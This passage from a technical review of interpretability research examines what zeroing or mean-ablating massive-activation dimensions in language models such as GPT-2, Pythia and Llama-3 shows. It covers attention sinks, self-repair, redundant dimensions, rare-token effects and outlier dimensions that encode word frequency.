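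Quintana and colleagues' experiment also shows that recovery is ambiguous. Mice became much worse at detecting faint patterns when the researchers silenced their primary visual cortex on a third of trials, but largely recovered when the silencing was continuous. The deficit returned when intermittent silencing resumed, and the researchers concluded that the region had been instructive all along. Shi and colleagues did something similar to continuous silencing when they fine-tuned Qwen3-4B with the first token's attention input zeroed. The model regained most of its accuracy, but this alone doesn't show that the input was structural.

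### Similar damage, different mechanisms

The clearest example in language models comes from a July 2026 preprint, *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (Li, 2026). Li took the three dimensions with the largest activations in each of three models and, at every layer boundary, set them to either zero or their median at that layer. The texts were 128 tokens long and began with a BOS token. Li measured the loss and how much attention went to the BOS token.

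| | GPT-2 | Pythia-410m | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwritten dimensions | 138, 378, 447 | 130, 357, 966 | 788, 1384, 4062 |
| Loss before and after | 3.8 → 8.3 | 3.4 → 9.2 | 3.2 → 14.1 |
| Attention to BOS before and after | 0.547 → 0.550 | 0.640 → 0.713 | 0.675 → 0.049 |

Li lists the losses without naming the models. The table follows the order the paper uses elsewhere, which fits the usual pattern that larger models have lower loss. Overwriting random dimensions raised the loss by at most 0.18 in any model.

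Ablating the three dimensions raised loss substantially in all three models, but the attention sink disappeared only in Llama-3-8B. The sink was unchanged in GPT-2 and grew slightly stronger in Pythia-410m, so the sink's disappearance cannot explain the damage in those two models. A second internal measure estimates how far an attention pattern, applied repeatedly, can magnify differences between tokens before they die out. It rose from 1.41 to 7.44 in Llama-3-8B but only from 1.94 to 2.40 in GPT-2, and it fell from 1.63 to 1.14 in Pythia-410m.

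GPT-2's sink survived without the three largest dimensions, even though the timing made GPT-2 look like a good candidate for a model in which the large values create the sink. Massive activations appear two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia-410m, and at the same layer in Llama-3-8B.

Li calls the intervention "equally destructive" in GPT-2 and Pythia-410m, but the loss rose by 4.5 nats in GPT-2 and 5.8 in Pythia-410m. In Llama-3-8B it rose by 10.9. Uniform guessing would give a loss of about 10.8 for the two smaller models, which have vocabularies of roughly 50,000 tokens, and about 11.8 for Llama-3-8B, which has 128,000. When these increases are added to the models' original losses, Llama-3-8B did worse than uniform guessing, while the other two kept some ability to predict.

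Li's GPT-2 result differs from an earlier one by Owen and colleagues, who found that the model tolerates zeroing. They edited only its massive activations, at the layer where these first appear, whereas Li overwrote the three dimensions at every token and every layer boundary. Li's edit kept later blocks from restoring the massive activations and also removed any role the dimensions play at ordinary tokens. That role could be structural or meaningful, and we can't tell which from the rise in loss.

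Li concludes that the mechanism depends on architecture. In Li's account, the sink forms through a few large dimensions in models like Llama-3-8B, which use RMSNorm and encode position by rotating all of each query and key, and it forms elsewhere in models with LayerNorm. Three models are too few to establish this, since they also differ in size and training data, and Li tested only eight text sequences. "Elsewhere" might also mean dimensions outside the top three. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues capped all the largest values in Pythia-410M, not only those in three dimensions, the sinks generally weakened.

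### Was the median just another zero?

Li's second replacement value was a median, but the paper doesn't specify which tokens went into it. Without knowing that, we can't tell if the replacement tested whether the model needs only a constant.

According to *House of Cards* (2024), the BOS token in Llama-3-8B has massive activations wherever it appears, while delimiters such as full stops have none. A word that spikes at the start of a text stops spiking when a BOS token precedes it. Each of Li's sequences should therefore contain about one spike among 128 values, so replacing the BOS token's value with the median over all tokens would remove the spike almost as completely as replacing it with zero.

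A median over BOS tokens alone would have kept the spike, and the sink should then have survived. Since the sink collapsed, Li's Llama-3-8B figures almost certainly come from zeroing or from a median over all tokens, either of which removes the spike's constant value. The experiment shows that Llama-3-8B depends on large values in these dimensions, but not whether their variation between texts matters.

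The two replacements may have differed more in GPT-2. Timkey and van Schijndel found that in its layers 2 to 11, tokens at the first position had an average cosine similarity above 0.99 with one another, and tokens at other positions averaged 0.623. Unrelated vectors would average about zero, so ordinary tokens in GPT-2 seem to share large values too. If these values lie in the three dimensions that Li overwrote, the median in those dimensions could be far from zero. Overwriting with the median would then keep a typical value at ordinary tokens but remove the larger value at the first token. Li reports only one loss for each model and doesn't specify which replacement produced it.

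### Where the extra damage comes from

Part of the damage from zeroing is spoofing, which can work through neurons that are normally inactive. For example, a neuron might compute $\text{ReLU}(50 - x)$, which is $50 - x$ when that is positive and zero otherwise. If $x$ stays near 100 in all texts, the neuron always outputs zero, so nothing in training pushed its active output to be sensible. Zeroing $x$ makes the neuron output 50, which affects later layers. The resulting errors would occur even if $x$ carried no information.

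Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that unfamiliar states, which no text produces, are hard to avoid when researchers edit single coordinates. Suppose a model's normal states fill a disc of radius $r$. One state lies at the edge along the first axis and another at the edge along the second. Combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives a point at distance

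$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} \approx 1.41\,r$$

from the centre, well outside the disc. They prove that some swap of this kind leaves the normal region unless that region is a box aligned with the axes. The paired spikes of LLaMA2-7B are far from a box, because they rise and fall together in an almost fixed ratio. Zeroing one and keeping the other produces a combination that no text does.

Leaving the normal region is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but Grant and colleagues also give an example where it does matter. In their small network, a positive score means class A, and inputs from class B score zero. When they add the difference between the two class averages to an input from class B, its score rises to 0.5. The entire score comes from a unit that is inactive for every normal input of either class, so the rise does not show that the network normally uses this difference to tell the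 classes apart. The effect disappears when they move the edited state back into the range of normal class A states.

*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that zeroing a whole attention head or MLP block, even an irrelevant one, can disturb relevant components later in the network, because they all read from the same residual stream. The researchers had to keep more components to maintain performance with zero ablation than with mean ablation, so zeroing made more of the network look necessary.

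Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether misleading interventions can be recognised by how far they push a model's state from normal. They planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts but could become active after an intervention, so Liu and Chen knew which interventions had succeeded through them. On prompts that called for "he" or "she", two common distance measures did worse than chance at identifying these misleading interventions, which tended to leave the state closer to normal than genuine ones did.

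Liu and Chen had more success looking at later layers. They forced each later MLP neuron back into its normal range and measured how much of the intervention's effect remained. This identified the misleading cases well when a pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, but often failed when only the combination of neuron values was abnormal. In the models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended heavily on out-of-range neurons. That is reassuring for edits that insert another input's values or move a state along a learned direction. It is weaker evidence about removing a value in the thousands, a much larger change that Liu and Chen did not test.

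Zeroing a large spike also changes how RMSNorm scales every other coordinate. In the earlier example, the vector's length falls from 2,500 to 32. The cosine between the old and new vectors is $32/2500 \approx 0.013$, so editing one coordinate turns the next block's input by more than 89 degrees.

At a sink token, that change spreads to the rest of the text through attention. If a head attends equally to every available token, its weight on the BOS token is $1/i$ at position $i$. Over 128 positions, this weight averages 0.042 and the attention entropy averages $\ln(128!)/128 \approx 3.88$ nats. After the intervention on Llama-3-8B, Li measured an average BOS weight of 0.049 and an average entropy of 3.84 nats, up from 1.37 nats before the intervention. If these averages cover all positions, the typical head was spreading its attention almost evenly over the text.

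This casts doubt on Li's conclusion that the effect is "surgical", removing the sink and nothing else. Li bases this on the average attention weights, which barely changed for each token's weight on itself (0.047 to 0.044) or on the previous token (0.046 to 0.040). But perfectly even attention would give averages of about 0.042 and 0.035, close to what Li measured, so the figures are also compatible with heads losing most of their selectivity. In that case, heads that had written almost nothing, because the sink's value vector is close to zero, would now add a blend of all earlier tokens to the residual stream. This damage would occur whatever the overwritten dimensions encoded.

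### Edits of equal size

The random dimensions in Li's experiment are not a control of equal size. Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, matched the size of their edits when they compared changing a vector's length with changing its direction in Pythia-410M. For a vector $\mathbf{h}$ and a chosen distance $\delta$, they either multiplied the vector by $\alpha$ or rotated it by an angle $\theta$ in a random direction:

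$$\alpha = 1 \pm \frac{\delta}{\lVert\mathbf{h}\rVert}, \qquad \theta = \arccos\left(1 - \frac{\delta^2}{2\lVert\mathbf{h}\rVert^2}\right)$$

Both edits move the vector by exactly $\delta$. For a vector of length 20 and $\delta = 5$, the first edit changes its length by 25% and the second turns it by about 14 degrees. Vardhan and Teja applied the edits to every token at each of layers 8 to 15. The unedited model had a loss of 4.107.

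| Distance $\delta$ | Rise in loss, length changed | Rise in loss, direction changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.368 |
| 5 | 0.700 | 3.757 |
| 20 | 5.433 | 7.750 |

At the smallest distance, rotation did about 40 times as much damage as scaling. The gap narrowed for larger edits, probably because the model's performance was already nearly as bad as it could get. The size of an edit doesn't determine the damage by itself, which supports using matched controls. But a difference in damage between matched edits doesn't show that one of them removed more information.

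The result also depended on the measure. The untouched model scored 89.5% on a test of choosing between correct and incorrect verb forms, such as "the dogs run" and "the dogs runs". With $\delta = 5$, scaling lowered this score to 69.1%, while rotation lowered it only to 87.9%. A researcher would conclude from loss that direction matters more than length, but would conclude the opposite from this grammar test.

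Small errors can also grow on the way to the output. With $\delta = 5$, the rotated vectors were 35.9 away from their normal values by layer 15 and 123.8 away at the final layer. For the scaled vectors, the distances were 12.7 and 38.9. Errors partly accumulated up to layer 15 because the researchers repeated the edit at eight layers, as Li did at every layer. Both distances then roughly tripled after layer 15, although there were no more edits. Some of that increase may come from vectors getting longer with depth, so the distances may overstate the growth in relative error. Even so, the loss reflects both the original edit and how later layers changed its effects.

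The pattern did not hold in every model. Rotation again did more damage to the loss in OPT-1.3B, but in TinyLlama-1.1B, small changes in length did about five times as much damage as rotations. Vardhan and Teja suspect that RMSNorm is responsible, since the other models use LayerNorm. That explanation is incomplete, because both kinds of normalisation remove a vector's overall length before a block processes the vector.

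Two other studies found that edits of equal size can have very different effects. *Fisher-IRG* (2026) compared matched edits in several language and vision models. Every model had layers where one edit changed the predictions far more than the other, including 27 of 28 layers in Qwen2.5 and 22 of 32 in LLaMA-3. *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (2026) studied how models keep track of timers. Moving the internal state towards a chosen timer value made a simple linear readout give that value in 94.2% of cases, compared with 6.6% for a random edit of the same length.

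The timer result is better evidence of content than a large loss would be, because the researchers predicted which value would appear, not just that something would change. Researchers who zero a dimension usually don't make such a specific prediction. The timer result is still only a reading of the internal state, and the readout could pick up a variable that the model doesn't use.

### What zeroing is good for

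Zeroing a dimension does show that the trained model depends on its value, either directly or through other computations that the edit disturbs. Grant and colleagues stress that whether an unfamiliar state is a problem depends on the claim being tested. It undermines a claim about how the model works on normal text. It matters much less to an engineer who wants to know whether compression can safely round a dimension to zero, because compression would create the same unfamiliar state. Li's Llama-3-8B result is a useful warning to that engineer even if the three dimensions hold no information.

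The training comparisons by Sun and colleagues showed that this dependence is a property of the particular trained model and that predicting text does not require it. The dependence is also only partial. Shi and colleagues report that removing attention sinks completely made performance worse, while weakening them moderately improved it.

Zeroing a dimension can also put an upper limit on how much information about the text a model loses when it can no longer use that dimension's variation. Li and Janson's optimal ablation never moves the predictions further than zeroing does, so this loss is at most the harm from zeroing. When zeroing does enormous harm, the limit is too high to rule anything out. For LLaMA2-7B's sink dimensions, the limit is consistent with losing all information about the text, although mean ablation showed almost no loss.

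Measurements inside the model can narrow the explanation further. Vardhan and Teja repeated their edits while restoring the attention blocks' outputs from an unedited run. In Pythia-410M, this undid 28.4% of the damage from rotation and 15.2% of the damage from scaling, so most of the damage reached the output by routes other than attention. These percentages are approximate because the restored attention outputs also give later MLP blocks information that the edit had removed. In OPT-1.3B, restoring attention helped more after scaling than after rotation.

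The same repair on Llama-3-8B would estimate how much of the 10.9-nat rise in loss came from disrupted attention, which Li's measurements cannot show. For GPT-2, they show that the sink was intact, so the damage must have another cause. The ablation may have removed a constant that the model needs for something else, changed the scale of the residual stream, put the model in an unfamiliar state, or removed information about the text at ordinary tokens. Overwriting the dimensions only at the BOS token, and then only at the other tokens, would show where the damage arises but not which of these causes is responsible.

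## Why does a small change in output not show that a dimension is empty?

Zeroing GPT-2's massive activations at the layer where they first appear barely raises its perplexity. The model may still use them when they are present. An ablation test measures how well a model performs without a value, and a model can often perform nearly as well without a value that it normally uses.

### When later layers make up for the loss

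The best-documented reason is self-repair, in which later layers compensate for an ablation. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured it in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind, using 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. A layer's direct effect is how much its own output, multiplied by the unembedding matrix, adds to the logit of the model's top token. Its total effect is how much that logit falls when the layer's output is replaced with its output on another prompt. The total effect was smaller than the direct effect in most layers and prompts. Without self-repair, it should be at least as large, because it also includes any harm to later layers.

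Later layers had changed in two ways. In one example, attention layer 20 added more to the top token's logit after the researchers ablated attention layer 18. Some late MLP blocks, which normally lower that logit, also lowered it less. For ablations in the middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. DeepMind had trained the model without dropout, which switches off random units during training, so dropout cannot explain the result.

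McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to separate the two changes. Suppose a component's value $x$ normally equals some input $u$, and the output is

$$y = x + f(x,u)$$

If $f = -x$, a later block erases whatever the component writes, and $y$ is zero with or without it. If $f$ is zero when $x = u$ but becomes $u$ when $x$ is removed, a backup replaces the component, and $y$ equals $u$ either way. Zeroing $x$ leaves $y$ unchanged in both cases, but only with the backup did the component's information reach the output before ablation, so there the test misses a component that was contributing to the output.

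Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair on ordinary text by ablating single attention heads in several model families. Their largest tests used a million tokens of The Pile, a public training dataset. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely from token to token. Removing a head sometimes improved the prediction.

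Part of the repair required no response from any later block. If $S$ and $S'$ are the numbers by which the final normalisation divides the vector before and after the ablation, and $\Delta D$ is the change in the head's direct effect, then with later blocks held fixed

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta D$$

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, of which the head supplied 0.5. If removing the head shortens the vector so that $S/S' = 1.02$, the logit changes by $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the 0.51 loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

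Zeroing a dimension that is still very large at the final normalisation can change the scale far more. Rushing and Nanda recommend holding the divisor at its original value during the ablation, which removes this effect.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose*, an October 2026 preprint by Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, questions whether later layers respond to damage at all. The researchers asked Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the preference for the right answer. The researchers moved these neurons in steps from their value on one statement to their value on its opposite, and measured what 81 later units contributed at each step. Of these units, 68 changed roughly in proportion to the step, whereas a backup that switches on when the signal fails should do nothing at first and then jump.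 Of the 68, 52 pushed against the neurons' signal. On this account, later units oppose the signal even when nothing is ablated, and an ablation only releases that opposition.

Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the change in the audited units. That need not contradict the 30% figure, because swapping a neuron's value for its opposite may hardly shorten the vector, whereas removing a head usually shortens it. The study covers one task at one output position, and all its units had some visible link to words for truth or falsity.

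Layers also partly cancel one another's output when nobody intervenes. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, the two additions pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine of about −0.2. If both have the same length, the second layer cancels a fifth of what the first wrote. They also found that a layer cancels more when the previous layer writes more, so removing a layer's contribution also removes part of the next layer's correction. They found no such pattern in GPT-2 or Phi. Since researchers first found backup heads in GPT-2, self-repair must happen in more than one way.

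Llama-3.1-8B made about 12 of these corrections per newline token and none at the BOS token. This kind of repair is therefore more likely to hide a content dimension at ordinary tokens than a sink dimension at the BOS token. These studies all ablated layers, heads or neurons, not single coordinates of the residual stream. If a coordinate is overwritten only once, a later block could write its value again, but it is unknown whether this explains why zeroing has little effect on GPT-2.

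### Two copies of the same information

A model can also lose a dimension without harm because another one holds the same information. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1 in French text and 0 in English text, and a later layer sets the gap between the logits of a French word and an English word to

$$4\min(1,\; x_1 + x_2) - 2$$

The table shows what happens on a French text if these two words are the only options.

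| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Probability of the French word | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.88 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.88 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 1.52 |

Both dimensions look empty when tested one at a time, but together they decide the language. Single ablations miss copies like these only when one copy is enough for later layers, which the cap at 1 ensures here. If the gap were $2(x_1 + x_2) - 2$, removing either dimension would lower the probability to 0.5, a divergence of 0.33 nats.

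Philosophers call an effect with several sufficient causes overdetermined. Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that interpretability researchers systematically miss such causes, because they usually check whether the output would have changed without one component.

Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", GPT-2-small scores "Mary" 2.57 logits higher than "John". Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing the three attention heads that mainly write the name reduces this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing all eleven heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. They also prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component under any score that measures components one at a time in the intact model.

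Ablating dimensions together could address this problem, but there are too many combinations to test them all. A vector of 4,096 coordinates has about 8.4 million pairs, 11.4 billion triples, and $10^{1233}$ subsets of any size. At one second per test, testing a single layer would take 97 days for the pairs and over 360 years for the triples.

A short list of candidates makes combinations easier to test, since ten dimensions have only 45 pairs and 1,023 non-empty subsets. Ablating the whole list at once is also useful, because a small joint effect rules out copies within the list, unless the dimensions' effects on the output cancel, as they seem to in OPT-13B. But a candidate's copy may be an ordinary-looking dimension outside the list.

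To search more widely, Gong and colleagues first remove a suspected set of components, then measure how much the effect of ablating each remaining component grows. The number of tests rises only in proportion to the number of components. In GPT-2-small, this method ranked a backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model. The 94% fell to about 40% when they started by removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage, so the method depends on removing the right components first. It would also miss three interchangeable copies if the first removal took out only one, because ablating either of the other two would still have little effect.

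Some functions have no compact backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the connections that four models used for the concept of animacy, then repeated the search that had identified them and found almost nothing. The paper notes that a backup spread over many more connections could still exist.

### Changes too small to cross a boundary

An ablation may move a dimension that matters, but not far enough to make a difference. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took the residual stream vectors $A$ and $B$ that two prompts produce at the last token after the first layer. They then ran the first prompt with mixtures of the two,

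$$A + \alpha(B - A)$$

for 50 values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1, and measured how far the vector after the last layer moved. One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words ending in "in". The output hardly changed at first, jumped over a narrow range of $\alpha$, and then hardly changed again. Janiak and colleagues call the flat parts stable regions.

They repeated the test with 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts in OLMo and Qwen2 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jumps were steeper in larger models and became steeper over training, while the outputs of untrained models changed almost evenly from one prompt to the other. GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models gave similar results, but Gemma did not.

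An ablation test can miss a content dimension that supplies only part of the difference between two regions. Suppose the output jumps halfway from $A$ to $B$, and freezing one dimension moves the vector a third of the way. The output may barely change even though that dimension and a few others together select the next word. The experiment moved whole vectors along one line, so it does not show how often this happens with single coordinates. Researchers can check by overwriting a dimension with a series of values, first within its normal range and then beyond it. A flat response across the normal range is better evidence that the dimension is empty than a small change after a single replacement, though it does not test joint changes with other dimensions.

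### Effects on a few tokens

Suppose that fixing a dimension at its mean costs 2 nats on one token in a thousand and nothing elsewhere. On an affected token, the probability of the right answer falls by a factor of 7.4, for example from 0.74 to 0.10. The average cost is

$$0.001 \times 2 + 0.999 \times 0 = 0.002 \text{ nats}$$

If a model uses a dimension only for code, dates or one language, ablating that dimension could raise the model's perplexity on general text only slightly, for example from 10 to 10.02.

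In the best-known evidence that sink dimensions are structural, fixing LLaMA2-7B's massive activations at their means raised the average loss by up to about 0.002 nats per token. The activations most likely carry almost nothing about the text, but an average this small could also come from a large effect on one token in a thousand.

Small samples make rare effects even easier to miss. Li's test of three models used only 1,024 tokens of text. If affected tokens occur at random once in a thousand, a sample of that size has a 36% chance of containing none. The real chance would be higher because dates and code come in clusters.

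Rushing and Nanda studied rare effects by looking separately at the 2% of tokens where each head had the largest direct effect, and they warn that averages over all text hide a lot of detail. The natural equivalent for a single dimension is to test the tokens where its value is furthest from its mean. LLaMA2-70B's spikes at the token "2" in dates would be a good place to start.

A useful report of an ablation would give the median KL divergence, the 99th and 99.9th percentiles, and examples of the most affected tokens. It would also give the same figures for random dimensions, because even a harmless edit affects some tokens more than others. The test text should include code, several languages and documents full of numbers, with separate results for each. Otherwise, the apparent importance of a specialised dimension depends on the mixture of texts.

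### Changes that the score does not register

Next-token measures score the prediction at each position given the original text. When a model writes its own text, each changed token becomes part of the input for later tokens. If an ablation has a 1% chance of changing the top token at each position, independently, a 200-token answer has a $0.99^{200}$, or about 13%, chance of staying the same. Different wording isn't necessarily worse, so researchers need to examine the finished text as well as count changes.

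Two measures of the same intervention can differ greatly. In *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, Wu and Summa (2026) studied Stable Diffusion 3, an image generator that turns noise into an image over many steps. At each step, they blocked attention to the token that received the most attention in each head of a middle layer. Over 553 prompts, the average score for how well the image matched the prompt changed by −0.0005 (95% confidence interval: −0.0017 to 0.0007). Two scores that predict human preferences did not change significantly either.

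The images themselves changed a lot. In a separate comparison on 64 prompts, Wu and Summa blocked the same token in every head. Blocking the most-attended token produced images at a perceptual distance of 0.35 from the originals, where zero means identical, compared with 0.05 for a random token. When they blocked 10 or 50 tokens, one of the preference scores fell more for sinks than for random tokens, but the match to the prompt stayed about the same. A researcher who measured only that match would have concluded that the sinks did nothing.

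The comparison with language models is loose because Wu and Summa blocked attention instead of overwriting dimensions, and their sinks were mostly prompt tokens, almost never at the first position. According to *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (2026), it is unclear how far findings carry over even between diffusion models and image generators that work token by token.

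Some effects can be measured inside the model but don't reach the output on the tested texts. Earlier work on Pythia-70M had found a feature that promotes the next number in a list, but not how the model computes that feature, because the search kept only components that affected the final prediction. Mueller instead searched for components that affected the feature's activation, and found a chain from units that detect particular numbers, through units that detect lists of numbers, to units that detect increasing sequences. A dimension early in such a chain could supply information that later layers use, even if ablating it barely changed the output.

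## Have any high-energy dimensions been found to carry content?

Several groups report that high-energy dimensions carry information, but the information is not always about the text. A value can reflect language in general, such as the fact that "the" is a common word. Such a value stays the same whatever the model reads, so a dimension that reflects only language in general is not a content dimension as defined earlier. A value can also reflect the kind of text, and differ between a biology question and a mathematics question but not between two biology questions. Or it can reflect the particular text, such as which of two topics a news story has reached.

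The best evidence that high-energy dimensions carry content is for a general preference for common words. There are also signs of information about particular texts, but mostly in directions that combine several coordinates.

### A built-in preference for common words

Macocco and colleagues gave eight models 100 words from Wikipedia and compared their next-token predictions with the token that actually followed. They tested each model intact, with its last-layer outlier dimensions set to zero, and with all last-layer dimensions except the outliers set to zero.

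| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy, outliers zeroed | Accuracy, only outliers kept | Different tokens predicted, intact → outliers zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 4.7% | 7,504 → 11,116 |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 1.7% | 6,334 → 7,098 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 1.2% | 8,034 → 12,030 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 7.4% | 8,317 → 13,320 |
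| Qwen-14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 1.3% | 8,171 → 11,233 |
| StableLM-12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 0.0% | 8,029 → 1,821 |
| Gemma-9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 0.1% | 8,229 → 8,539 |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 0.0% | 7,911 → 9,026 |

Zeroing the same number of random dimensions never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points, and keeping only random dimensions always left accuracy below 0.1%.

With only its outlier dimensions left, Pythia-12B predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 texts and "a" for 5,015. Llama-3-8B mostly predicted "in", commas and opening brackets. These are sensible guesses without any information about the text, since "the" and "a" together were correct 7.5% of the time.

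The reason lies in how the model computes logits. If $O$ is the set of outlier dimensions, $h_i$ the last-layer value in dimension $i$ and $u_{v,i}$ the unembedding weight of token $v$ in that dimension, then

$$\text{logit}_v = \sum_{i \in O} u_{v,i}\,h_i \;+ \sum_{i \notin O} u_{v,i}\,h_i$$

When Pythia-12B predicts "the", its 36 outlier dimensions add about 5 to that token's logit, roughly as much as the other 5,084 dimensions combined. Macocco and colleagues found that the outliers add about the same amount to the logit of "the" even where the model predicts "States", although they had expected that the outliers might lower it where "the" would be wrong. The model still predicts "States" because the other dimensions raise the logit of "States" by enough to outweigh the outliers' contribution to "the".

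The table below illustrates this with invented numbers, apart from the 5.

| Text so far ends in | Candidate | From outliers | From the rest | Logit | Logit with outliers zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "United" | "the" | 5 | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| "United" | "States" | 1 | 13 | 14 | 13 |
| "he walked to" | "the" | 5 | 6 | 11 | 6 |
| "he walked to" | "town" | 1 | 8 | 9 | 8 |

Zeroing the outliers doesn't change the prediction after "United", where the context makes the next token clear. After "he walked to", the context is less decisive, and zeroing changes the prediction from "the" to "town". A lead of 4 in the logit multiplies a token's odds by $e^4$, or about 55, so the preference for common tokens decides many close cases. This would explain why most of the models predicted a wider range of tokens after the ablation and were right less often. In Pythia-12B, the rank correlation between how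 common a token is and how often the model predicts it fell from 0.70 to 0.53.

If the outlier values were identical for every text, the first sum would be a fixed number for each token, in effect a bias. This bias would encode which tokens are common in the training text, unlike the constant behind an attention sink, which gives heads somewhere to put surplus attention and could do so in any language. The model would apply the same bias after "United" as anywhere else, so the bias would carry no information about the meaning of the current text. Most of the knowledge about token frequency is in the unembedding weights, and the dimensions only supply the numbers that those weights multiply.

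The loss figures show roughly how much this knowledge improves prediction. Pythia-12B's median loss on the correct token was 1.9 nats in the intact model, 9.0 with only the outlier dimensions left, and 10.7 with only random dimensions left. The last figure is about what uniform guessing would give.

The values are not completely constant, however. If they were, a model reduced to these dimensions would produce the same logits, and so the same answer, for all 50,000 texts. OPT-13B came close, answering "I" for 46,181 of them, but Pythia-12B gave 195 different answers. The values of many of Pythia-12B's outlier dimensions also correlate with how common the predicted token is, so these dimensions may carry some information about whether a common word is due next, which would be content about the particular text. Fixing the dimensions at their means would show how much the model relies on this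 information, but Macocco and colleagues set them to zero.

The fixed part seems to come directly from the weights. In Pythia-12B, 43 coordinates stand out in the second-strongest output direction of the last MLP, and 25 of them are outlier dimensions, far more than chance would produce. The final normalisation also has unusually large weights and biases in many outlier dimensions.

Pythia-12B's predictions reflected word frequency before the model had these dimensions. After 500 training steps, it had a single outlier dimension and already predicted common words too often. By step 4,000 it had 38, but zeroing them reduced accuracy by only 0.4 points. At step 64,000 it had 21, and zeroing them reduced accuracy by 5.4 points. So the outlier dimensions gradually took on a function that the network had previously performed in other ways.

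Three models don't fit this account. In Gemma-9B and OPT-13B, the outliers' contributions to the logits cancel out. Ablating the outliers reduces accuracy more in StableLM-12B than in any other model, but it also narrows the range of tokens the model predicts, and the outliers alone don't favour common words. StableLM-12B's outlier dimensions clearly matter, but their function is unknown.

### Why BERT's outliers seemed to do the opposite

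An older experiment on BERT, which fills in missing words instead of continuing a text, also linked outlier dimensions to word frequency, but in the other direction. In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) repeated work by Kovaleva and colleagues (2021). They disabled dimensions 308 and 381 in BERT-base by zeroing their normalisation weight and bias in all 12 layers, which changes 48 of the model's 110 million parameters. Accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 84.5% to 58.4%. Removing two random dimensions had no effect.

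Puccetti and colleagues hid 15% of the tokens in 200,000 Wikipedia sentences and had BERT fill them in. Without its outlier dimensions, BERT predicted common tokens more often and rare ones less often. Macocco and colleagues found the reverse, and suggest that the type of model and how the dimensions were chosen may explain the difference.

Where the edit is made probably matters too. Macocco and colleagues changed only the values that the unembedding reads, which removed a preference for common words and left the rest of the computation intact. Puccetti and colleagues changed every layer. In their example, attention heads in layer 10 normally concentrate on a few tokens, mostly punctuation and the special markers at the ends of the input, and this pattern vanished when they removed the outliers. A model whose attention no longer works has less context to use, and without context, common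 words are the best guess. On this reading, BERT relied on knowledge of word frequency stored elsewhere, and its outliers behaved more like sink dimensions than like a frequency bias.

BERT's outliers vary with the frequency of the input token, not the token being predicted. For dimension 381, this correlation is highest in the middle layers, and removing the dimension also does the most harm there, in layers 4 to 6. For dimension 308, the correlation is strongest in the first layers, but removing the dimension hurts word prediction most in the last ones. The correlation therefore can't explain why removing dimension 308 hurts prediction, and for dimension 381 the match may be a coincidence.

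Other types of models give mixed evidence about the role of word frequency. Puccetti and colleagues found no outliers in a protein model or an audio model, and suggest that this is because both have vocabularies of only 30 to 40 tokens. But an image classifier, which has no word frequencies to learn, did have candidate outliers. Removing two dimensions cut its accuracy from 92.5% to 84.9% on a test with 100 categories, and from 98.6% to 98.5% on one with ten.

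### Dimensions for a subject or a task

Roh, Cho and Kim (2026), in *Embracing Anisotropy*, make the strongest claim for content in single coordinates, arguing that a model's largest dimensions are specialised by subject and can be used to control the model. They mainly studied the chat version of Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, on 57 subjects from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. For each subject, they used 50 questions to pick dimensions and another 50 to test them.

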